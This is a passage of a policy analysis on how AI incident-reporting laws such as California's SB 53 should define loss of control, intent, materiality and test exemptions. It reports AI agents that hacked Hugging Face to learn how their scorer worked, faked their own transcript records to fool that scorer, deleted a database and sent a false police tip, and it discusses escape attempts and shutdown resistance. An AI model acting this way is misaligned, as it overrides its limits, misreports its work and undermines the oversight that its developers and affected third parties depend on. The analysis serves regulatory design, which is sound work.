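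The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A human hacker who had written that could hardly claim to have broken in by accident. Most of the agents would probably not have attacked Hugging Face if they could have learned how the scorer worked another way, so the formal test also suggests intent. The intrusion looks intentional under any approach that allows a machine to have intentions.

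It is much less clear whether the agents meant to deceive OpenAI. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. At least 20% showed an interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions, all small-scale tests. When the agents explained the tampering, they said it was meant to trick the scorer.

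The faked records are plainly deceptive techniques under SB 53's deception entry. If the scorer was one of OpenAI's controls, the agents used them to subvert a control. If it was only a grading tool, the damage to OpenAI's records was a side effect, like Alice's car. Either way, OpenAI's staff could no longer fully trust the logs. A strict intent test would therefore give a developer a credible argument for not reporting an event that the regulator would very much want to know about.

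In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers who disclaim any special expertise in AI say they see "little evidence" that the agents acted of their own volition. They argue that the agents had learned their tactics in training, where undetected cheating earned a reward. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, vast computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox.

METR's findings are compatible with most of this. The two accounts differ mainly over what should count as will or intent. A burglar taught by an older brother still intends to steal, and the essay compares the models' training to how people learn. The essay also says that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, which is a reason to leave volition out of the definition. If the definition required intent, an official in the Office of Emergency Services would have to settle what counts as intent before deciding whether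 a report was due.

### Proving intent before the deadline

METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and had about 285 selected transcripts for its first two visits. The second visit began on August 5, the day SB 53's deadline would have expired if it ran from OpenAI's announcement. METR received a much fuller set for its last visit, on August 15 and 16, when OpenAI was still investigating. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full inquiry, including whether an agent tried to deceive people, could take weeks or months. A narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

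The experiments that Ward and colleagues propose would have been impossible in this case. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on one unreleased research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. METR could not query it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Locking the model away was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could hold an outcome fixed and see whether the model still attacked. Even with access, an investigator would have to consider combinations of motives. METR's analysis found seven kinds of motive, which give 127 possible combinations, and Ward and colleagues concede that checking every combination is infeasible.

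The agents' written reasoning is better evidence of intent than courts usually have for a person. But the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and for this they used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. The evidence also exists only while models reason in words that people can follow. METR notes that OpenAI tries not to train models on the content of their reasoning. But if an incriminating sentence could trigger a report or a fine, developers would have a motive to train such sentences away, which would hide the intent without changing the conduct.

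The effect of an intent test would depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the state had to show that a model intended to evade control, a developer could usually choose not to report an incident and defend that choice. If the developer had to show that the model had no such intent, a cautious developer would report almost every odd event, bringing back the over-reporting that critics fear.

Intent does separate malfunction from evasion in the server example, where the agent's reasons are known. In a real incident, a developer can at least compare the word "evading" with its logs. Under an intent test, it would instead have to establish the model's reasons, which METR could do only tentatively after six days on site and about $400,000 of computing credits. Legislators would do better to base the duty to report on what the model did, and to ask about its apparent aims in a later report,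 after there has been time to investigate. For the crime list, they could state that a model's conduct counts if a jury would infer the necessary intent from the same acts by a person. That would exclude the double billing and include the false invoices without requiring anyone to decide whether a machine can want money.

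## Whether a materiality limit keeps out the trivial without hiding warnings

Materiality limits cover only risks, contributions or events that are significant enough. They rely on a developer's judgment of how serious an event looks, which it can often make within days even if it needs weeks to work out why its model did something. SB 53 contains several such limits, but the text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), never defines "material".

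### Three uses of "material" and a condition about harm

SB 53 limits catastrophic risk to a "foreseeable and material risk". The harm floor sets how severe the outcome must be, so "material" mostly concerns how likely that outcome is. A one-in-a-trillion chance that a model will cause 60 deaths is presumably immaterial, and a one-in-fifty chance is surely material. The act sets no threshold between the two, but a large developer can choose one for its own framework.

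The developer's activities must also "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a limit on causation. Suppose an unattended agent and an ordinary computer virus together drain $1.2 billion from a bank. If the agent moved only $40,000 and the virus would have taken the rest anyway, the agent's contribution is hardly material. If the agent instead found the password that let the virus in, its contribution is material even if it moved no money. The exclusion for harm that a model causes together with other software applies the same test to the model itself.

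The third use is in the reporting entry on deception, which requires behaviour that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". To judge an increase, a developer needs some idea of the risk before the event, and the Hugging Face breach showed how easily people can disagree about that. Because "catastrophic risk" includes the other two limits, a developer that finds a forged log entry has to decide whether it demonstrates a material increase in a material risk of a material contribution to a catastrophe.

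The condition "causing death or bodily injury", which applies to loss of control, differs from all three. It concerns something that has already happened, so no one has to estimate a probability. A medical record will usually settle whether anyone was hurt, though the cause may still be in dispute. But the condition ignores significance. It counts a bruise even if the injury reveals nothing about the model, but not an escape that nearly killed a hundred people and by luck hurt no one. A materiality limit, applied well, would exclude the bruise and include the escape.

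### Probability and magnitude

American securities law has a well-developed test for whether information about an event that may never happen is "material". In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), Basic had publicly denied that it was in merger talks, then announced a merger, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Some lower courts had treated merger talks as immaterial until the companies agreed in principle on price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected that rule, reasoning that it was easy to apply but that treating any single fact as always decisive would cover too much or too little. Under *Basic*, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the total mix of information available. When the event is uncertain, courts must balance the probability that it will occur against its magnitude for the company.

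The usual shorthand for materiality is to multiply the probability of a loss by its magnitude. Suppose a model under test finds a gap in its sandbox and tries to copy itself to a rented server, but a firewall blocks the attempt and nobody is hurt. The developer's reviewers agree that such an attempt could end in a $1 billion loss but disagree about how likely that is. They treat the event as material if the expected loss exceeds the $20,000 cost of reporting it. These figures are invented.

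| Estimated chance of a $1 billion loss | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 | Trivial |
| 1 in 50,000 | $20,000 | Borderline |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000,000 | Material |

The most optimistic and most pessimistic reviewers' estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, and the log of the blocked attempt isn't enough to tell who is right. A record of harmless attempts would not help much either. If *n* similar attempts pass without a catastrophe, we can be about 95% confident that the chance is below 3/*n*, so the developer would need 150,000 harmless escape attempts to show that it is below 1 in 50,000. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. Even if those were 80 similar, harmless attempts, they would show only that the chance was below about 1 in 27, which is compatible with every row of the table.

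Merger talks are much easier to assess. The Supreme Court pointed to evidence such as board resolutions, instructions to bankers and negotiations between the companies' leaders. Mergers are also common enough that people have a sense of how often talks succeed, and each negotiation succeeds or fails, usually within months.

The phrase "materially increased" is also unclear because the act doesn't specify whether to measure the increase in relative or absolute terms. If the blocked attempt leads the reviewers to raise their estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000, the estimated risk has doubled, but it has risen by only a thousandth of a percentage point. The developer could truthfully describe the change either way.

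Securities law treats information as material if it would matter to a reasonable investor, but SB 53 doesn't specify whose view counts. An official who prepares for emergencies would probably want to hear about a much smaller chance of disaster than the developer would think worth reporting. A court could adopt the official's point of view, which would better fit the purpose of a reporting rule, but until one does, the developer will use its own.

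### How other reporting rules treat minor events

Other American regulators have faced the complaint that their incident rules would bury them in trivia, and three of them have tried different remedies.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uses the word "material" itself as the limit. Since December 2023, its rules have required public companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to make that decision without unreasonable delay. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists this duty among those that would continue alongside a new federal cyber law. Before these rules, the SEC had only guidance on disclosing such incidents, so there is no earlier, wider duty to compare them with to see how many reports the limit keeps out.

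The limit did not prevent over-reporting. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's corporation finance division, asked companies to stop using the heading for material incidents when they had not yet decided whether an incident was material, or had decided it was not. He worried that investors would mistake minor incidents for major ones. The agency still favors limiting disclosure to material information. In May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind its climate disclosure rules, partly because they were inconsistent with a materiality-based approach, and its chairman said disclosure should have "materiality as the North Star".

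Congress took a different approach to critical infrastructure in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). In April 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed rules that would require organisations to report a "substantial" cyber incident within 72 hours. CISA estimates that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The proposal defines a substantial incident by its effects, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) lists four: substantial damage to the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data; serious consequences for safety; significant disruption of the company's work; and a significant compromise through a third party.

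The list names the effects a company has to look for, but it qualifies each one with a different adjective, so how much is enough remains unclear. Commenters feared that the definition would flood CISA with reports of low-impact incidents, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. Inside Privacy's *CISA Announces Town Halls to Gather Input on CIRCIA Proposed Rule* reports that CISA made the question of which incidents should count as substantial a topic for public meetings in 2026.

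CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and then a target of May 2026, according to CyberScoop (2026), and it missed another target in September. It sent the rule to the White House on October 1, and the review was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. For now only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, so nobody can yet say whether the definition would produce a flood of reports.

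The best evidence comes from car crash reporting. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and certain driver-assistance systems, which help a human driver. The original threshold for automated driving systems was very low. Any injury or property damage required a monthly report, according to Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), a law firm's note.

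NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025, raised the threshold for reporting crashes. Companies now have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle has to be towed away. Other crashes of these systems go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Crashes with less damage must be reported only if the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved. The change therefore mostly exempts small bumps in which another driver ran into the automated car.

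NHTSA's May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), estimates that the new version takes companies 19,208 hours a year, 39% less than the previous 31,319. Not all of that reduction comes from the higher threshold. Nearly half of it, 5,639 hours, comes from abolishing categories of paperwork, and the amendments also ended monthly filings by companies with no crashes to report. NHTSA still expects about 9,100 new crash reports a year because use of the technology is growing, so a count of reports before and after June 2025 would mix the effects of the threshold and that growth.

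NHTSA concluded from reading thousands of reports that "fender bender" reports were less likely to lead to action than the reports it kept, and that dropping them freed staff for more severe crashes. One commenter wanted to drop reports on driver-assistance systems, but those had informed numerous investigations. These are the agency's own judgments, without published figures on how many reports of each kind led to action, but it has no obvious reason to discard reports it finds useful.

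NHTSA also refused to require reports of near misses, saying they would add to the burden. This supports the case for narrow AI laws, but NHTSA also checks police reports, press coverage and complaints from car owners to learn what companies leave out. An AI model's failed escape from a developer's test environment would not appear in such sources, because no one outside the company would see it.

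The design of NHTSA's rule may matter more for AI than its exact threshold. The agency kept a broad, objective definition of a crash to spare companies "subjective judgment calls", and they must report an alleged crash once they hear of it, even if they haven't verified the facts. Reporting that an airbag went off requires no estimate. The $1,000 limit does, but a mechanic can check it. California's deception entry depends on a risk estimate that nobody can check in the same way. NHTSA also requires more reports from systems that drive without a human, so it treats autonomy as a reason to hear about smaller events.

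### Grading events instead of drawing one line

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose sorting events by degree. They wrote it for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, because they feared that the lack of a workable definition would encourage false alarms and cause people to miss early warnings.

They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 for which they could estimate an economic cost. They then placed these on a graph with two axes. Severity combines how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is the difficulty of stopping the harm. The result is three grades:

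- *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage or suffering that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* covers harm that is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, which is the U.S. Department of Homeland Security's 2011 threshold of $1 billion for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The scale runs from 0, for a loss of $1, to 100, for $550 trillion, and each step multiplies the loss by the same factor. The $1.4 billion line falls at 62, and SB 53's minimum of $1 billion in property damage falls at 61. The two thresholds are almost the same on this scale, though nothing indicates that California's legislature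 had the federal figure in mind.

Stix and colleagues count the Replit agent's deletion of a live database as a Deviation, along with a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made when a user had told it only to find the cheapest option. If the Replit deletion had cost $100,000, an invented figure, it would score 34. Their example of a serious event, taken from another paper, is a scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People pull the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. This is Bounded loss of control because people eventually regain control.

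The scale separates these two cases well, but it has trouble with the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face contained the intrusion within days and the known damage was small, so by cost the breach is a Deviation, like the deleted database. Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for both axes, so a model that is very hard to stop but has not yet cost anyone money also scores low for persistence. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect proxy and that the boundaries are approximate, and they warn that some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events.

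The evidence for the $1.4 billion line is thin as well. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, about 20 times more, so any line between the two figures would fit the scenarios equally well. Stix and colleagues infer from them that "loss of control" does not cover today's events, but disaster scenarios would leave out smaller events whether or not the term covers them. The inference also can't apply to SB 53's reporting entry, under which one injury is enough.

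Apollo Research's own summary, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), argues that each grade should carry different legal obligations but doesn't specify them. A drafter could require periodic totals of Deviations and immediate notice of Bounded events, much as NHTSA has monthly and five-day reporting tracks. But everything that AI agents had done by late 2025, from making an unwanted purchase to deleting a database, falls into the lowest grade. A reporting law would need to divide that grade further, but Stix and colleagues set it aside for the rest of their report.

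### Who decides what is material

Whatever scale a materiality limit uses, under SB 53 the company that would have to file the report is the one that applies it. It does so after the event, when it already knows that nothing terrible happened. This is the main objection to materiality limits, and it applies most strongly to near misses. Engineers who have just watched the firewall block the escape attempt are likely to judge the danger small because the safeguard worked.

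A wrong decision also leaves little trace. SB 53 requires a report to explain why an incident qualifies, but doesn't require a developer to record why another incident did not. In securities law, investors who lost money may sue and argue over what the company knew and when. After a near miss, nobody has lost anything, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

A materiality limit can also hide a series of small events if a developer judges each one separately. Suppose each of 80 escape attempts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $10,000 per attempt, less than the $20,000 cost of a report, so the developer files nothing. The expected loss from all 80 attempts is $800,000. The SEC's rule partly deals with this by counting a series of related intrusions as one incident. Mascellino reports that CISA, which revised its reporting form in November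 2026, hopes better data will let it connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents. Neither method works on events that companies have individually dismissed and never recorded.

The best reply is that companies sometimes disclose more than they have to. The companies Gerding complained about disclosed incidents they had not found to be material, presumably because they feared being accused of hiding something. California's reports are confidential, so a developer risks less by filing a doubtful one. The developer also knows the model better than anyone in a state office. But an intrusion by outside criminals often becomes public anyway, through customers or the criminals themselves, so a company has good reason to disclose it first. A developer has less to fear from keeping quiet about a model's failed attempt to escape its test environment.

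NHTSA's experience also suggests collecting reports of minor events before narrowing the reporting requirement. The agency collected reports of minor crashes for four years before deciding which kinds it could do without. California started with a narrow definition, and its Office of Emergency Services has no comparable set of reports that would show which small AI events are uninformative. Engineers at the companies may know, but the state can't check their conclusions.

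Materiality is therefore a reasonable limit on what a developer must plan for, but a poor test of whether it must report an event to the state at all. It would work better as a test of how quickly and in how much detail the developer must report. If legislators keep it as a trigger for reporting, they could at least require developers to log the events they judge immaterial, with a sentence or two of reasons. An inspector who checked 100 entries at random and found none badly judged could be fairly confident that the developer had misjudged no more than about 3% of the log. The inspector still could not tell whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, but could check whether the developer used the same estimate when it sought more money for security as when it had a model's escape to report.

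## Listing specific acts, exempting tests and delegating the definition

A materiality limit depends on an estimate that nobody outside the company can check. Legislators can instead ask plainer questions, such as whether a model broke into somebody else's computer or whether its conduct stayed inside a test, or they can let an agency write and revise the definition. These approaches are attractive because they avoid judgments about how autonomous a model was, what it intended or how much likelier a catastrophe became, although their wording still requires some of those judgments.

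### The conduct that OpenAI named

On August 22, 2026, a month after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed that developers monitor models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, in which a model gets past "a third party's security controls" and compromises that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

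As quoted, the proposal concerns monitoring. A developer could detect a break-in and still not have to report it to the state, unless legislators also changed the definition of an incident. Large developers must already assess the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use, as Diario TI points out, so the new duty would mainly make them watch for harm to outsiders. But legislators could easily move the phrase into the reporting rules, and it is specific enough to be worth testing there.

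The Hugging Face breach fits it because the agents got past the company's defences and reached five customer datasets. Anthropic's three incidents fit at least the first half, because the relevant barrier is the victim's. Anthropic had left its own test environment open by mistake, which made "evading the control" hard to apply, but that doesn't matter here.

The word "and" excludes many acts, because an act must meet both halves of the phrase. A model that hijacks a website or wipes a hospital's records has got past somebody's controls but hasn't necessarily exposed anything confidential. The visa applications and the false police tip meet neither half, because they went through forms that anyone could fill in. The phrase is also too broad in one respect, because it doesn't mention permission. If a bank hires a security firm whose agent breaks into the bank's network to find weak points,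 the agent does exactly what the phrase describes. Adding "without the third party's permission" would solve that.

Courts have some experience with the idea of getting past a barrier. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He had broken his department's rules, but the Court held that he had not broken the federal law against unauthorised computer access, because his job gave him access to the database. His purpose made no difference. A developer could likewise check whether an agent had access to a system far more easily than it could work out the agent's motives. But the rule would not cover an agent that misuses access it legitimately has, like the bookkeeper's agent that moved the tenants' deposits.

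The biggest gap is sabotage inside the developer's own systems. The agents' earlier intrusion into OpenAI's own repository and the outage they caused on July 4 involved no third party, so OpenAI's wording would not have covered either event. If a law had covered them and OpenAI had understood the cause of the outage the same day, SB 53's 15-day deadline would have expired on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 48-hour deadline would have expired on July 6, three days before the first recorded action against Hugging Face. Even a report filed by then might not have prevented the attack, since SB 53 gives the state no power to halt an experiment.

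OpenAI's wording therefore mostly covers events that somebody else can detect, as Hugging Face did when it found its own intruders. It does not apply where only the developer can see what happened, which is where a reporting duty is most useful.

A longer list could fill the gap. It could, for example, add a model copying its weights to a machine that the developer did not choose, switching off or falsifying its monitoring, and obtaining access rights that nobody gave it. An engineer could look for each of these in a log without deciding whether control had been "lost". But the last would also cover an agent that finds an administrator's password and uses it for a harmless chore, which would bring back some of the trivial cases that critics complain about. The list would also become outdated and need regular revision.

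### Tests designed to elicit the behaviour

SB 53 exempts tests only in its reporting entry on deception, which counts deceptive techniques only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers who want to know whether a model would lie to its developer have to give it a motive and an opportunity, for example by telling it that another model will replace it tomorrow and giving it access to the monitoring software. If the model then acts deceptively, the test has worked and nothing has gone wrong.

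Without the exemption, and leaving aside the entry's condition about increased risk, a company that ran 10,000 such trials and caught the model lying in 2% of them would have 200 incidents to report. Running only 1,000 trials would reduce that to about 20, but the company would learn less. A behaviour that occurs once in 2,000 trials would turn up about five times in 10,000, but a company that ran only 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of missing it. The rule would therefore discourage the tests most likely to find rare dangers.

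The exemption can also leave the state without information it would surely want. If a new model lies in 40% of trials and its predecessor lied in 2%, the developer doesn't have to file an incident report. A large developer might mention the result in its safety framework or in its summaries for the Office of Emergency Services, but smaller frontier developers don't have to produce either.

The exemption is harder to apply to a test of hacking skill. OpenAI's evaluation was meant to elicit hacking, but "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, so the exemption arguably does not apply, as Arnold and Llerena pointed out. OpenAI could answer that a hacking test with the safety filters switched off is meant to draw out everything a model can do to defeat defences, including fooling a monitor. But if a court accepted this, any developer could add "and deception" to the stated purpose of every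 test and exempt whatever happened in it. It is also unclear from the phrase whether the exemption covers an event that starts inside a test and ends on another company's servers.

A clearer exemption would depend on whether the conduct stayed within the test environment. Before each run, the developer would write down the machines, accounts and networks the model may use. The exemption would cover anything the model did within them, whatever the test was for. It would end once the model changed anything, or opened anything non-public, outside them.

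Under this rule, the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three incidents are reportable, as is the intrusion into OpenAI's repository if OpenAI had not listed it. A model that lies to a pretend supervisor in a sandbox is exempt. The visa applications are reportable because the model moved from a practice form to a live one. Critics could call that over-inclusive, since the State Department processed none of them, but one short report about 20 forms seems a small burden.

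A developer could try to get around the rule by defining the test environment too broadly. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police while working on randomly chosen live web pages, so Anthropic could truthfully have listed the whole web as the environment. Legislators could prevent this by treating other people's systems as outside the environment unless their owners have agreed to the test. Reading a public page would still be harmless under the rule, but submitting a form would not.

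The boundary also removes the need to trust the model's account. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. If a developer keeps its network records on a machine the model cannot reach, those records will show whether the model left the environment, even if its transcript is false.

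But a model can deceive without leaving its environment, as some of OpenAI's agents did when they wrote false entries in their own transcripts. The boundary would therefore have to supplement the deception entry, not replace it.

### What California's report recommended

In a September order, Newsom had asked for a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover that summer's events. The Government Operations Agency responded with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which drew on advice from four outside experts. The governor's November 18 press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), summarizes the relevant recommendation as "expand safety incident reporting". CalMatters describes it in similar terms and adds the 48-hour deadline for critical incidents. In *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*,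 the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan mentions a 24-hour deadline when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

The recommendation in these summaries amounts to more and earlier reporting. A drafter working from them would still have to decide whether to cover near misses, every loss of control or a list of acts.

The shorter deadline makes that choice more pressing. A company with 15 days can have its lawyers and engineers debate what "loss of control" means, but with 48 hours, whoever is on duty that weekend may have to decide. METR and Redwood's investigators could not determine within weeks what the agents had intended. A 48-hour rule can work if developers only have to determine whether a model opened non-public files on someone else's server. It would work badly if they had to judge whether an event demonstrated a material increase in risk, unless the law let them send a brief notice first and explain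 later.

The report also recommended that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown, which CalMatters describes as a power to be used when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. In Al Bayan's more detailed account, the developer would have the first responsibility for containing a failure, and the state would step in only if there were a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the company could not or would not act. The order would stay in force while the company appealed. Developers would need protocols for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access in coordination with cloud providers. Independent experts would test whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

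On these accounts, loss of control is not enough to trigger a shutdown. If an escaped model is harmless, or the company catches it, the state has no reason to intervene. The situation must also be severe, and the company must have failed to act. These conditions are sensible, since a company can see whether it has contained a system, and officials can ask for proof. Evasion matters more in the tests of the protocol, where the experts can define it concretely, such as by whether any copy of the model kept running after the shutdown order.

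Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management blog, complains that the shutdown proposals leave their triggers undefined. This is a minor source, but a shutdown has much higher stakes than incident reporting. If a model earns its developer $50 million a day (an invented figure), a ten-day shutdown costs $500 million, or 500 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. Courts tolerate vagueness in economic regulation partly because the penalties are mild, so a developer would have a much better case against a vague shutdown clause than against a vague reporting clause. Legislators should therefore not use one definition for both, because a broad definition that does little harm when it only requires a two-paragraph notice could do much more when it triggers a shutdown.

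### Borrowing a definition from an agency

The legislature could also require developers to report "critical safety incidents as defined by regulation" and leave the definition to an agency. The agency can publish worked examples, answer questions, draw on the reports it has already received, and revise its wording when AI agents do something new. The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Triage partly substitutes for narrow wording, because officials who can sort reports quickly can manage a wider definition.

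California would first have to decide which officials should write the definition, since one office receives the reports and another enforces the act. Delegation would help developers most if the resulting regulation bound both offices.

According to Matias and Zhang, New York's RAISE Act created an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. They also point out that no standards exist for AI incidents, and they expect transparency efforts to be unreliable until there are standards for incident reports and for the analysis that follows. If a legislature delegates the definition today, the agency will have no existing standards to work from.

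The federal guidance of October 2026 is the closest to a ready-made text. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA wrote it for developers that train and evaluate advanced agents. Hoefer reports that it defines a "control incident", which depends on an agent's significant uninstructed actions, and a "control near-miss", an event that stopped short of an incident but created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one". Developers that follow it preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before they restart a system.

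These definitions cover several cases that SB 53 handles poorly. The Hugging Face breach and the intrusion into OpenAI's repository both count as control incidents without any argument about deception. But "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable" leave as much room for disagreement as "material" does. The advantage is that a developer has to assess the action itself and not the chance of a catastrophe. The forklift that finished its queued moves after someone pressed pause ignored its operator's control, but it is still unclear whether ninety seconds of movement was "significant".

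The agencies also wrote the guidance as good practice, so a company improves its safety by reading it generously. A company facing a fine would read it as narrowly as it could. If California adopted the text by reference, it would have to decide whether later federal revisions apply automatically. Newsom, who accuses Trump of leaving AI regulation to the companies, might not want Washington to control the wording of a California law.

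The federal government has not settled on one scope either. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The Force is concerned with breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards), a wider range than the control incidents in the three agencies' guidance. Tam reports in *United States* that several bipartisan bills in Congress would make incident reporting mandatory, but none had become law when he wrote.

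### Protecting those who report, and checking those who don't

Safe harbours make a broad definition easier to obey, without changing it, by protecting a company that reports early. SB 53 already has a modest version, which exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. But California's rules still allow officials to share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. The exemption also doesn't stop the attorney general from using what a report reveals, or a plaintiff from demanding the company's own records in a lawsuit.

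The strength of the protection matters a great deal. In the earlier example of the $20,000 report, a purely self-interested company facing the risk of a lawsuit would file only if it put the chance of a fine above 52%. A safe harbour that halved the risk of a lawsuit would lower that threshold to 27%, and one that removed the risk would lower it to 2%.

The best-known model is in aviation, where pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If they report within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation, but not for deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. An AI version could forgive a developer's late or misclassified report, and perhaps a first containment failure, but not a decision to keep running an experiment after learning that agents were escaping. Courts would then have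 to judge only the company's intent, which they know how to do.

Safe harbours don't help with a company that never looks for problems. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting incidents. They recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper and strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest.

Auditors could check things that a company does not. In September, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the verification organisations as "effectively super-auditors" that could judge whether a model exceeds the minimum the law requires. An auditor could compare a developer's list of permitted test machines with its network records, or read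 a sample of the events the developer decided not to report.

The auditors' independence is in doubt. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them, according to CalMatters. To address this, California's report proposes licences that the state could revoke and suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies. Even fully independent auditors need standards to apply. The report would have the state set baseline standards for AI companies, but unless those standards define a test environment or an escape, each auditor will have to invent a definition.

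### The devices side by side

The ratings in the table are judgments about how well each device limits a duty to report incidents. They would change for a power to shut a model down, because an overly broad definition would do far more harm there.

| Device | Clarity | Over-inclusion | Under-inclusion | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No meaningful" human oversight | Clear only at the extremes | High on a strict reading | Misses rubber-stamped actions and models that criminals direct closely | Easy: add an approval prompt |
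| The model's intent | Poor | Low | Misses harm that the model foresaw but did not aim at | Easy if the state must prove intent |
| Materiality | Poor | Low | Misses near misses that the company thinks minor | Easy: the company decides and need not keep a record |
| Listed acts, in OpenAI's wording | Good | Low, if permission is an exception | High: sabotage inside the developer, destruction of data, misuse of legitimate access | Hard once a victim notices |
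| SB 53's test exemption | Fair | Low | High if a hacking test counts as a test for deception | Easy: broaden the test's stated purpose |
| Leaving the test environment | Good, with a list written in advance | Moderate: stray forms count | Misses deception inside the test | Harder, if other people's systems always count as outside |
| Definition by an agency | Poor at first, better as examples accumulate | Adjustable | Adjustable | Depends on how well the agency resists lobbying |

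The test boundary works for a developer's own experiments, where someone can write down in advance what a model may touch. It makes little sense for a customer's coding agent, which may need a new tool or website every few minutes, so a list of acts is the better limit there. In both settings, much depends on the phrase "without permission", and a drafter would have to specify whether the developer, the user or the owner of the system that the model entered can give that permission.
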